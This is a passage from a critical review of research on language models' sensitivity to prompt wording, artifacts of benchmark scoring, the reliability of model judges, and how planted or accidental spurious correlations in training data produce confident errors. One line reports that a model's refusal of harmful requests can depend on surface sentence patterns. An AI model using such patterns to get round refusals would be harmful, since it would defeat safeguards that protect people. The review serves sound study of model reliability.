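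Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. But some of the synonyms also changed what the question tests. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". A reader might work out what this means, but the question partly tests whether they know the theory by name. The researchers had told Llama to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check of the variants, so it is unclear how many questions have this problem.

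Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, it lost an average of only 0.8 points across six benchmarks when GPT-4o reworded the questions with different vocabulary. About 98% of human ratings of GPT-4o's paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that poor synonyms caused much of the larger loss.

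The rankings support the same conclusion. Kostić and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models change order. Replacing words with synonyms gave a τ of 0.98 on MMLU, so only two or three of the 253 pairs changed order. Most of the stronger models lost 8 to 10 points and stayed in nearly the same order, as expected if the synonyms made the same questions harder for all of them. On SQuAD, structural changes lowered scores much less but reversed about 16 pairs, for a τ of 0.87.

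### Changing the story of a problem

A model may answer a paraphrased question correctly because it still resembles one the model saw in training. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They changed each problem's story but kept the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about a spreading disease might become one about a rumor. They produced 685 variants from 100 problems, and all of the variants passed a human check.

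Across 14 model settings, the new stories lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary paraphrases of the same problems. These losses are unlikely to come from rigid scoring, because a program extracted the number and a second model checked the answer. Each model also answered every problem at least five times.

The paper gives more prominence to a drop of 4.0 points, which the researchers obtained after filtering the variants. They tried each variant on three other models. If all three solved it, they kept it only if its word overlap with the original fell within a middle range, which removed many easy variants. The strictest filter removed every variant that all three models had solved, and the average drop rose to 12.0 points. The 2.3-point drop is a fairer estimate of the effect of a new story, because the larger drops partly reflect the selection of hard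 problems.

Even the unfiltered variants do not all preserve meaning in the sense used here. In one problem, a shopper starts with $1,100 and has $11 left, while in another version she has 1% of her money left, which requires an extra calculation. Singh and colleagues found that models often made mistakes with indirect statements like this and with mixtures of cents and dollars. Some of the decline therefore comes from slightly harder problems.

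Models also seem to do better on familiar material. Accuracy generally fell as the variants shared fewer words with the original problems. In some faulty variants, the numbers had changed, but models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem, as if they had memorized it. In smaller tests beyond mathematics, accuracy fell by about 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a popular benchmark from 2022, but hardly changed on LogicBench, from 2024, or on NLR-BIRD, from late 2025. Singh and colleagues think models had memorized more of the older benchmark. That fits the results, but the three benchmarks also test different skills.

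### Size, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger models are not consistently more robust. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the word-level loss fell slightly with size among the Qwen models, from 9.3 points for the 4B model to 8.5 for the 8B and 7.5 for the 32B. But the loss from padding was more than twice as large for the 8B model as for the 4B. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than the 8B version in most of the tests but still lost 10.5 points to padding.

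Kostić and colleagues found that larger models' MMLU scores fell more when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. Part of this is a floor effect, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what random guessing gives, and could hardly score lower. The pattern is weak among models that could do the task. For example, Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points and Qwen3-235B lost 9.4. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

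Instruction tuning on varied instructions might reduce sensitivity to wording, but these studies can't isolate its effect because none compares the same model before and after tuning. Most of the models tested had such training and were still somewhat sensitive, though they might have been more sensitive without it.

Reasoning before answering slightly reduces prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without the reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the quality of the written reasoning. Its ratings were lower for the altered questions, so the alterations may make the reasoning worse too.

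The results for models trained to reason are similar. On Singh and colleagues' unfiltered variants, GPT-5 lost 2.2 points with minimal reasoning and 1.4 with medium reasoning, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. For GPT-5.1, the reasoning setting made almost no difference (2.9 and 2.8 points). OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, lost 2.0.

The leading models in these tests include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all of which have newer successors. The tests also don't all cover the same models. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mathematics problems with new stories, but Romanou and colleagues tested neither model with typos and padding.

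### How scoring can create apparent sensitivity

A test can record a change in accuracy even when the model's answers mean the same thing. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers in two ways.

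The first scoring method was the conventional one for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, this was likelihood scoring, which takes the most probable permitted option as the model's answer. For NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, the software measured word overlap with the correct answer. "Fifty years" scores 0.5 if the expected answer is "50 years", because only one of the two words matches.

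The second method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and used it to classify whether the model's answer matched the correct one.

The biggest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it was 0.005. The paper gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can span only about 0.02.

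Some prompt templates specify the form of the answer, such as "Option [choice]". Others list the options as 1 to 4 and end with "Response:", so a model could reasonably answer with a number, the text of the option or a whole sentence. Likelihood scoring measures only the forms the tester has specified, so it can miss a right answer that the model would have given in another form.

Rankings also became more stable, as measured by the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates. Each row below compares the two methods on the same models.

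| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 for conventional scoring and its table gives 0.59, but the improvement is large either way. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets, the rankings changed a lot even with the judge. A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, the conventional scoring software can recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and it gave equally stable rankings.

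Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when the judge scored the answers. This casts doubt on some of the large spreads in early studies of the Llama-2 family. Sclar and colleagues' colon example, in which two scoring methods gave opposite results, was an earlier sign of the problem.

However, Hua and colleagues kept the questions unchanged and varied only the instructions and layout around them, so we can infer little from their results about the effects of typos or reworded questions.

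Scoring may still explain part of what Romanou and colleagues found. They let each model reason freely but told it to put the letter of its final answer inside an answer tag, and their software read only the tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and had five quotation marks at each end. Random guessing would give roughly 20–25%, so many of the model's responses probably had no answer that the software could find. A response with no clear answer would also annoy a user, but it is a different failure from choosing the wrong option.

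The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of stronger models. In the main results, typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6%. In the chain-of-thought comparison, which excluded questions for which no answer could be extracted, its accuracy without written reasoning fell by only 2.8 points, from 92.0%. That comparison also gives more weight to the larger benchmarks, so missing answers may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a reason to treat the larger losses with caution.

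### Whether model judges are reliable

A model used as a judge may itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. The judges assessed whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two responses or the more relevant of two passages.

Each judge saw every item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers also repeated the instructions unchanged, to measure how often the judge disagreed with itself by chance. They then calculated

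cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings.

When Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether statements were true, its judgments matched 99% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 96% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 3 points. For coherence ratings, agreement fell 18 points, from 92% to 74%. Averaged over the judges with reliable results, the drop was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for relevance.

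The repeats matter because a very inconsistent judge can look insensitive to wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on only 67% of repeats. Rewording reduced this to 62%, a drop of just 5 points, because agreement was already so low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge was consistent on less than 90% of repeats.

The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious errors. One instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that understood both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. The new version has automated checks for this, but the researchers did not have independent people confirm that each pair of instructions calls for the same judgment.

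Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a study by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation 50 times, which should make the majority verdict much less subject to chance than a single verdict. Switching between equivalent instructions still changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The study covered only two judges, both from the same provider.

These results are a good reason not to compare scores from laboratories that use different judge prompts. They are a weaker objection to Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the easier task of deciding whether a response matched the correct answer it was given. Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges were given no correct answer, so judging whether a statement was true depended on their own knowledge.

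Hua and colleagues also kept their judge's instructions almost the same throughout each benchmark. An erratic judge would make scores vary between templates, so erratic judging could not easily explain why the scores became so steady. A judge that approved almost everything could make scores look falsely stable. To check for this, the researchers had three people assess 3,600 responses. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's overall, though less closely on NarrativeQA. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference.

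### What remains after better scoring

Some prompt sensitivity remains when humans judge the answers. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark and collected one model's answers to each under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the human verdict was the same every time. For the other 27%, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other, which counts as a known-answer error by the definition used here.

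Verdicts changed for 14% of ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of GPQA Diamond questions when Gemma-2-9B answered them, and for 12% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA when GPT-4.1-mini did. The SimpleQA templates added at most an encouraging sentence, such as one beginning "Let your knowledge shine". Because decoding was greedy, random sampling did not cause the changes, but a small shift in probability could have.

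Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates matter little. This is fair for estimating a model's average accuracy. Gemma-2-9B's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved because the changes largely canceled out. But a stable average is little help to someone who asks a question once, in one wording.

Average accuracy also still falls, but only modestly when the paraphrases are good. Under the more lenient scoring of Singh and colleagues, paraphrasing mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, with individual models ranging from a gain of 1.0 for Grok 3 to a loss of 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Heavy typos and extra spaces seem to do more damage, even to strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 5.1 points in the main results of Romanou and colleagues, but 2.8 when they excluded unreadable answers. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the damage.

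Some of the remaining changes may also come from underspecified questions. One GSM8K problem asks for Watson's April earnings, given his hours, pay and weekly bonus, but does not specify whether April counts as four weeks or 30 days. A variant by Singh and colleagues specifies four weeks, and models did better on variants that resolved ambiguities like this one. These variants add information, so a changed answer is not prompt sensitivity.

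## Training experiments that plant a misleading pattern

Tests of finished models can show that a new wording changed an answer, but they rarely show why. The wording may have been unfamiliar or harder to follow. A researcher who controls part of the training data can plant a spurious correlation in it, train a model, and test it on inputs where the correlation points to the wrong answer. If two models differ only in the strength of the planted correlation, a clear difference in their errors must come from that difference in strength.

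Researchers can plant a misleading pattern simply by leaving examples out of the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of restaurant reviews that keeps only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. A model trained on it learned to predict a positive verdict when "ambiance" appeared, though many diners like a restaurant's ambiance and dislike its food.

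An experiment like this shows that a pattern is enough to cause an error, but not that the same pattern caused an error in a commercial model. The commercial model's training data may lack the pattern or contain many counterexamples to it.

### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to associate a syntactic template with a subject area. They took facts from TRex, a dataset based on Wikipedia that stores each fact as a pair, such as Paris and France, and sorts the pairs by relation. Each of the 17 relations in the training set, which included country, genre and occupation, had its own template, so every sentence that linked a place to its country had the same sequence of parts of speech. The training set contained 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects.

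The researchers trained the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2 on these examples, then had each complete five kinds of prompt. For each kind, the table gives the paper's illustration, followed by the sentence the paper used for countries, with Paris filled in.

| Prompt | Illustration | Sentence for countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
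| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

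Only the paraphrase departs from the template. Each kind of prompt also came in two versions. An in-domain prompt used the template the model had learned for the relation being tested, while a cross-domain prompt used another relation's template. For example, with the template for genres, the exact prompt becomes "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with", and the expected answer is still France.

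These are the accuracies of the instruction-tuned models, in percent.

| Prompt | 1B in-domain | 1B cross-domain | 7B in-domain | 7B cross-domain | 13B in-domain | 13B cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonym | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonym | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Nonsense | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

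On exact prompts, the wrong template cut the 13B model's accuracy from 94% to 40%. Accuracy fell by an average of 51 points across all six models (three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning), and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

Larger models did handle in-domain paraphrases better, the condition closest to an ordinary rewording. When a paraphrase replaced the exact sentence, the 1B model lost 40 points and the 13B model lost 10.

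Shaib and colleagues infer from the antonym scores that syntax can override meaning. But their antonym sentence for countries hardly reverses the meaning. To lack a detachment from France is to be attached to it, so "France" is a sensible completion. Another antonym sentence does reverse the meaning, by saying that the subject "rarely connects to" something, but it has no single correct completion. A model that has just learned to end thousands of similar sentences with the linked name will probably do so again.

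The nonsense prompts are a better test of whether the sequence of parts of speech matters by itself, and the effect disappears with them. In-domain accuracy was between 13% and 24%, slightly lower than cross-domain accuracy at every model size. If the models had been responding to the template alone, accuracy on nonsense prompts should have been higher with the right template than with the wrong one. The models had probably learned something closer to a familiar way of phrasing a statement, which is preserved when words are replaced with synonyms but lost when they are replaced with random words.

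"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has become the study's best-known example. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often gave the correct answer "even when the question was complete nonsense", but in the planted experiment they usually answered nonsense questions incorrectly.

### What a neutral sentence leaves out

Another problem with the design is that the sentences are vague. Shaib and colleagues did this deliberately, so that a phrase such as "is located in" would not reveal the subject area. This isolates the template, but leaves nothing else in the prompt to indicate which fact the model should supply. Paris has a "fundamental association" with France, but also with the Seine and the Eiffel Tower. In the training data, only the template showed that the sentence called for a country.

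A model that sees Paris in a different relation's template therefore loses its only clue. Relying on the template was a reasonable way to learn this dataset, and the cross-domain scores don't show what would happen if the template suggested one answer and clear wording suggested another. "What food do they eat in Paris?" would test this, since the words plainly ask about food.

The paper's evidence on hallucination has the same weakness. Its appendix lists seven outputs from the 7B model, chosen at random from cases where the in-domain answer was right and the cross-domain answer was wrong. In the template for "instance of", which links a thing to its type, the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province", but the expected answer was "Spain". In the template for countries, it linked the United Kingdom to "England", but the expected answer was "London". Neither answer is much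 of a factual error, given how vague the prompts are.

Four of the seven prompts are nonsense, including one in which Ontario "becomes existential pancakes". The appendix reports no hallucination rate or measure of confidence. These results, which Shaib and colleagues call preliminary, are too limited to link syntactic templates to confident hallucination.

The planted-pattern experiment shows that a model can learn to use the pattern of a sentence as a signal of what kind of answer to give. This signal can strongly influence the answer when the words carry little information.

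### Looking for the same pattern in finished models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the pattern in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that puts items from older datasets into fixed templates. For example, in Sentiment140 the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and in E-SNLI it judges whether one sentence implies another. The table shows percent accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the templates.

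| Model | Sentiment140 in-domain | Sentiment140 cross-domain | E-SNLI in-domain | E-SNLI cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |

GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 44% is a weaker result than it looks because "in-domain" has a different meaning here. The researchers tried each item in every original template, then labeled a template in-domain for that item if the model answered correctly and cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. They dropped items that the model answered correctly in every template.

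This selection can create a gap even if templates have no effect. Suppose a test has two tweets and five templates. By luck and difficulty, the model labels an easy tweet correctly in four of the original templates and a hard one correctly in only one. Now suppose that, with synonyms, it labels the easy tweet correctly 80% of the time and the hard tweet 20% of the time, whatever the template. The in-domain group contains four prompts with the easy tweet and one with the hard tweet, for an expected accuracy of

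(4 × 80% + 1 × 20%) / 5 = 68%.

The cross-domain group has one prompt with the easy tweet and four with the hard one, which gives

(1 × 80% + 4 × 20%) / 5 = 32%.

The gap is 36 points, about as large as those for OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o on Sentiment140, and it comes entirely from the difficulty of the tweets.

Real questions differ in this way. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compared models' consistency across prompt changes with a random baseline. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper also found that no change was much more harmful than the others, and it describes the changes as acting mainly like noise. The example above assumes only noise and differences in difficulty.

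Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Some templates may suit a model better, and these would tend to work again with synonyms. But this could happen because a template is clearer or its answers are easier to score, rather than because the model saw it more often in training. OLMo-2-7B's instruction-tuning data are public, so the researchers might instead have classified its templates by how often they occurred with each task. That would have made the comparison independent of the model's answers.

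The samples also seem to have been small. All of GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of one-eighth, and all its cross-domain scores are multiples of one-ninth. The headline result could be 8 right answers out of 8 in-domain and 4 out of 9 cross-domain, although larger samples could give the same percentages.

Scores on altered instructions are hard to interpret too. GPT-4o scored 89% on in-domain E-SNLI prompts with nonsense instructions, twice its score with synonyms. The Sentiment140 prompts reproduced in the paper end with a list of the permitted labels. If the E-SNLI prompts also did, a model could have guessed the task from the sentences and labels without the instruction.

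One of the reproduced antonym prompts asks what is "not" the attitude of a tweet, but the expected answer is still the tweet's original label, "positive". GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral", which is correct for the question as worded. In another example it answered "positive", apparently ignoring the "not". A user might prefer that if the "not" were a typo, so it is unclear whether either response is a failure.

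Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because OLMo-2-7B was the only model they could confirm had trained on these tasks. They tested no reasoning models, and all the models they tested are now old. They also found that whether a model refused a harmful request could depend on its surface pattern.

### A surname that predicts a birthplace

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a different kind of pattern and examined models' confidence in the resulting errors, which Shaib and colleagues did not measure. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden and studied biomedical engineering.

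The researchers assigned an attribute to each surname. Each person received their surname's attribute with an adjustable probability, ρ, and a random one otherwise. The surname is useless for predicting the attribute at ρ = 0, but nearly always predicts it correctly at ρ = 0.9. This imitates real regularities, such as the association between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

Every statement in the training data was true of the invented people, so false text can't explain the errors. The first 10,000 people appeared in the main training data, each described with 50 different templates. The researchers trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters from scratch. They also continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a mixture of web text and rewritten biographies.

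To test the models trained from scratch, the researchers changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data, creating people the models had never read about. They then asked the models where the real and altered people were born. As ρ rose, the models more often answered questions about the altered people with the city assigned to the surname.

### Why the errors are confident

A calculation shows why such an answer can have a high probability. Suppose there are 200 possible cities and the surname Howell is paired with Camden. If ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the city, so a model that was not trained on text about Gracie Anne Howell should give each city a probability of 0.5%. With greedy decoding, the model would still name a city, but the low probability would indicate a guess, and repeated samples would mostly disagree.

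If ρ = 0.9, the probability of Camden is

0.9 + 0.1 / 200 = 0.9005.

About nine in ten samples would then be "Camden". The model has no more information about this person than before, but it has learned a rule that applies to her surname. Without such a rule, a model that lacks the information tends to spread probability over many answers instead of concentrating it on one.

If Gracie Anne Howell belonged to the same invented population, 90% would be the right level of confidence, because Camden would be correct about nine times out of ten. But the probability doesn't show whether the model is recalling a fact about her or applying a rule about Howells. The model would give a confident wrong answer about a Howell who was born elsewhere and who wasn't in its training data. Wang and colleagues count every answer about an unfamiliar person as a hallucination, because the person doesn't exist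 and has no birthplace.

They also prove a version of this argument for a simplified problem with two labels, +1 and −1. In some regions of the input space, 99% of the examples have the same label, so the labels average 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where the common label is −1. In another region the labels are random and average 0. The absolute value of the model's output is used as its confidence, and a detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

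With enough data, a model that generalises well will output about 0.98 or −0.98 for new points in the strongly patterned regions and about 0 for those in the random region. Any fixed threshold below 0.98, such as 0.5, catches guesses in the random region but lets every new point in the patterned regions through. A model that only memorised its training examples would output 0 for every new point, so its guesses would be easy to detect, but it would have learned nothing it could apply elsewhere.

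This makes the problem a consequence of useful learning, because the tendency that lets a model infer something sensible about a new case also makes it confident when the case is an exception. However, the proof covers kernel regression, a much simpler method that resembles very wide neural networks under certain assumptions. It applies to a fixed threshold on one measure of confidence, and doesn't rule out better detectors for language models.

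### Detection, refusal training and scale

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of separating answers about familiar people from answers about unfamiliar ones. Some used token probabilities. One of these was perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is each token's probability. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 each has a perplexity of about 1.1, while one with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 5. They also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it processes a question and its answer.

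Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most could no longer separate the two groups reliably. The probes showed the same decline, even though they use the model's internal state. Results with SmolLM2-1.7B were similar, so the effect isn't limited to models trained only on invented biographies.

Shared names can't explain the decline. The altered people had the same first name and surname as someone in the training data, which could have led a model to confuse the two, but this was true at every value of ρ. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the researchers used randomly generated people instead of altered ones.

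The researchers then tried refusal training. They added questions about unfamiliar people to the instruction-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, and tested the models on 5,000 familiar people and 5,000 new unfamiliar ones. Both groups' names followed the same distribution, so a name alone was not enough to determine whom to refuse.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people. They also answered fewer questions about familiar people correctly, which the paper's main text describes as a loss of factual recall. In the appendix's more detailed breakdown for a medium-sized model, however, the model gave almost no wrong answers about familiar people, and most of the lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" too often.

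The surname pattern therefore made this model worse at distinguishing facts it had learned from facts it hadn't, but did little to make it misstate the ones it had learned. Both unnecessary refusals and answers to questions it should have declined became more common. One plausible explanation is that when the association is strong, the surname produces a likely answer for familiar and unfamiliar people alike, which makes the two harder for the model to distinguish.

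This limits what the study can explain about known-answer errors, because its clearest confident errors concern people the model never read about.

The refusals did not generalise well either. According to the appendix, training a model to say "I don't know" about one attribute of unfamiliar people, such as their birth city, did little to make it refuse questions about other attributes.

Larger models did no better at recall or refusal over a range from roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper concludes that these hallucinations are "immune to model scaling", but the largest models it trained on the planted pattern are far smaller than those behind current chatbots. A much larger model might remember individuals more distinctly, though by the calculation above it would probably learn the surname rule too.

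### Linking the pattern to the form of the question

Wang and colleagues also planted a pattern in the wording of the questions, which is closer to prompt sensitivity. During instruction tuning, they set an adjustable probability that questions about one attribute, profession, would use a fixed template. Otherwise, the software chose from all the available templates.

Without this arbitrary correlation between a question's form and its subject, perplexity separated familiar from unfamiliar people almost perfectly. Its performance collapsed as the correlation grew stronger, and most of the other methods also got worse.

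For refusal training, the researchers applied the link only to questions about unfamiliar people, so the template helped predict whether "I don't know" was the correct answer. As the link became stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and answered fewer questions about familiar people correctly. A model can therefore learn to say "I don't know" because of the form of a question rather than because it lacks the fact.

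This is the most direct experimental evidence in either study linking question form to confident error. But the experiment planted an association between a template and a whole category of question in a small model. It does not show how often paraphrasing a question makes a large model stop giving the correct answer.

### Signs of the same effect in larger models

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect outside their invented world by testing GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA. They couldn't control what these models had learned, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly two names were associated. They divided the number of articles that mention both names by the number that mention either.

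In one case, the model was asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve joined in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association score between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the score for the correct one (0.0099). The general link between her profession and the organization may have overridden the specific fact about her.

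Across the dataset, models reported more confidence and answered more consistently when their answer was more strongly associated with the names in the question. Detection methods also did worse on these questions for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the two models on which the researchers could run the full set.

These results fit the experiments that planted a pattern, but they can't establish the cause. Names also appear together because true facts connect them, so a strong association is often good evidence for an answer, and some of the extra confidence may be justified. Questions about well-known people and organizations may also differ in other ways. Isolating the cause would require changing the associations in the training data and retraining the model.

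### Misleading patterns that developers planted by accident

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger and more realistic dataset in *Chunky Post-Training*. They studied Tülu 3, a family of models that the research institute Ai2 built by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 has released all the data from this training, so researchers can search it for unintended patterns.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples teach it to correct a false assumption about an invention. In one, a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to reject true assumptions too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he "did not invent the lightning rod", although he did.

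To test whether these examples caused the false denials, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of them and different numbers of properly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the corrections or adding the proper answers made the false denials less common. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false assumptions in every case, so developers can reduce the false denials without losing the intended behavior.

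The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users in various ways, and removing the rest of that set also lowered the rate of false denials. The experiment covers only supervised training, not the reinforcement learning that follows it in the full Tülu 3 process. But it comes closer than the invented biographies to showing how a finished chatbot could acquire a confident error, because the misleading pattern occurred in data that developers used.

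The same data link a change in a prompt's formatting to a different kind of hallucination. In one set of mathematics problems, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for equations, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. About 65% of the responses in that set use a Python algebra tool. Tülu 3 has no access to the tool when it answers users, but it sometimes writes the code anyway and makes up the result.

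Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the made-up results were often wrong. The researchers did not retrain the model without the LaTeX problems, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the false denials. Still, this is plausibly a case where a change that preserves meaning causes hallucination through a spurious correlation.

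Murray and colleagues followed several such patterns through later preference training and reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers also compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters for three patterns. All three sizes had learned the patterns, but the smallest model was the most consistently affected.

Tülu 3 denied real inventions much less often when the researchers placed other exchanges before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves examples of denial. The behavior seems tied to short questions with nothing before them, as in the training data. A test that uses only isolated questions may therefore overstate how often the error would occur in a longer conversation.

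Murray and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data are not public, sometimes called a correct sum incorrect, depending on how the question was worded. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They tested many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?"

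These are known-answer errors, and in the reply about 5+8 the model gives the right sum without hedging. Training examples that reward contradiction could explain these errors, as they do in Tülu 3. But Murray and colleagues found no clear syntactic or formatting pattern in the wordings that failed, and they did not trace the errors to Anthropic's data, so the cause remains unknown.

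## Theories of why models follow surface form and guess

The experiments with planted patterns explain particular errors, but not why wording affects language models in general or why models answer when they lack the information. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately, and the theory of guessing is much better developed than the theories of prompt sensitivity.

### Probable and improbable text

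McCoy, who led the word-overlap study described earlier, proposed a general explanation with Yao and other colleagues in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that training a model to predict text affects everything it does later. The model should therefore do best when the task, the input and the correct output are all probable as text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

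One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows the same procedure whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sequences of words and 13% when they were improbable. On this view, a model asked who succeeded Balfour might answer Asquith instead of Campbell-Bannerman partly because Asquith held the office for longer and probably appears in more text.

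These scores are out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored much higher, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but still did better with probable text than with improbable text. Since o1-preview is also long out of date, the size of the effect in current models is unclear.

The account predicts that a rare wording will lower accuracy even if it preserves the meaning. It doesn't explain what happens inside the model when the wording changes.

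### A calculation from the model's internal states

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tries to explain prompt sensitivity. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and each layer turns these lists into new ones. Let h be one of these lists, called a hidden state, and let f(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Two equivalent prompts produce two states, h₀ and h₁.

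A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its slopes at that point. Keeping only the first term gives

f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g, the gradient, lists how steeply f rises with each number in h₀. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum cannot be larger than the lengths of the two lists multiplied together:

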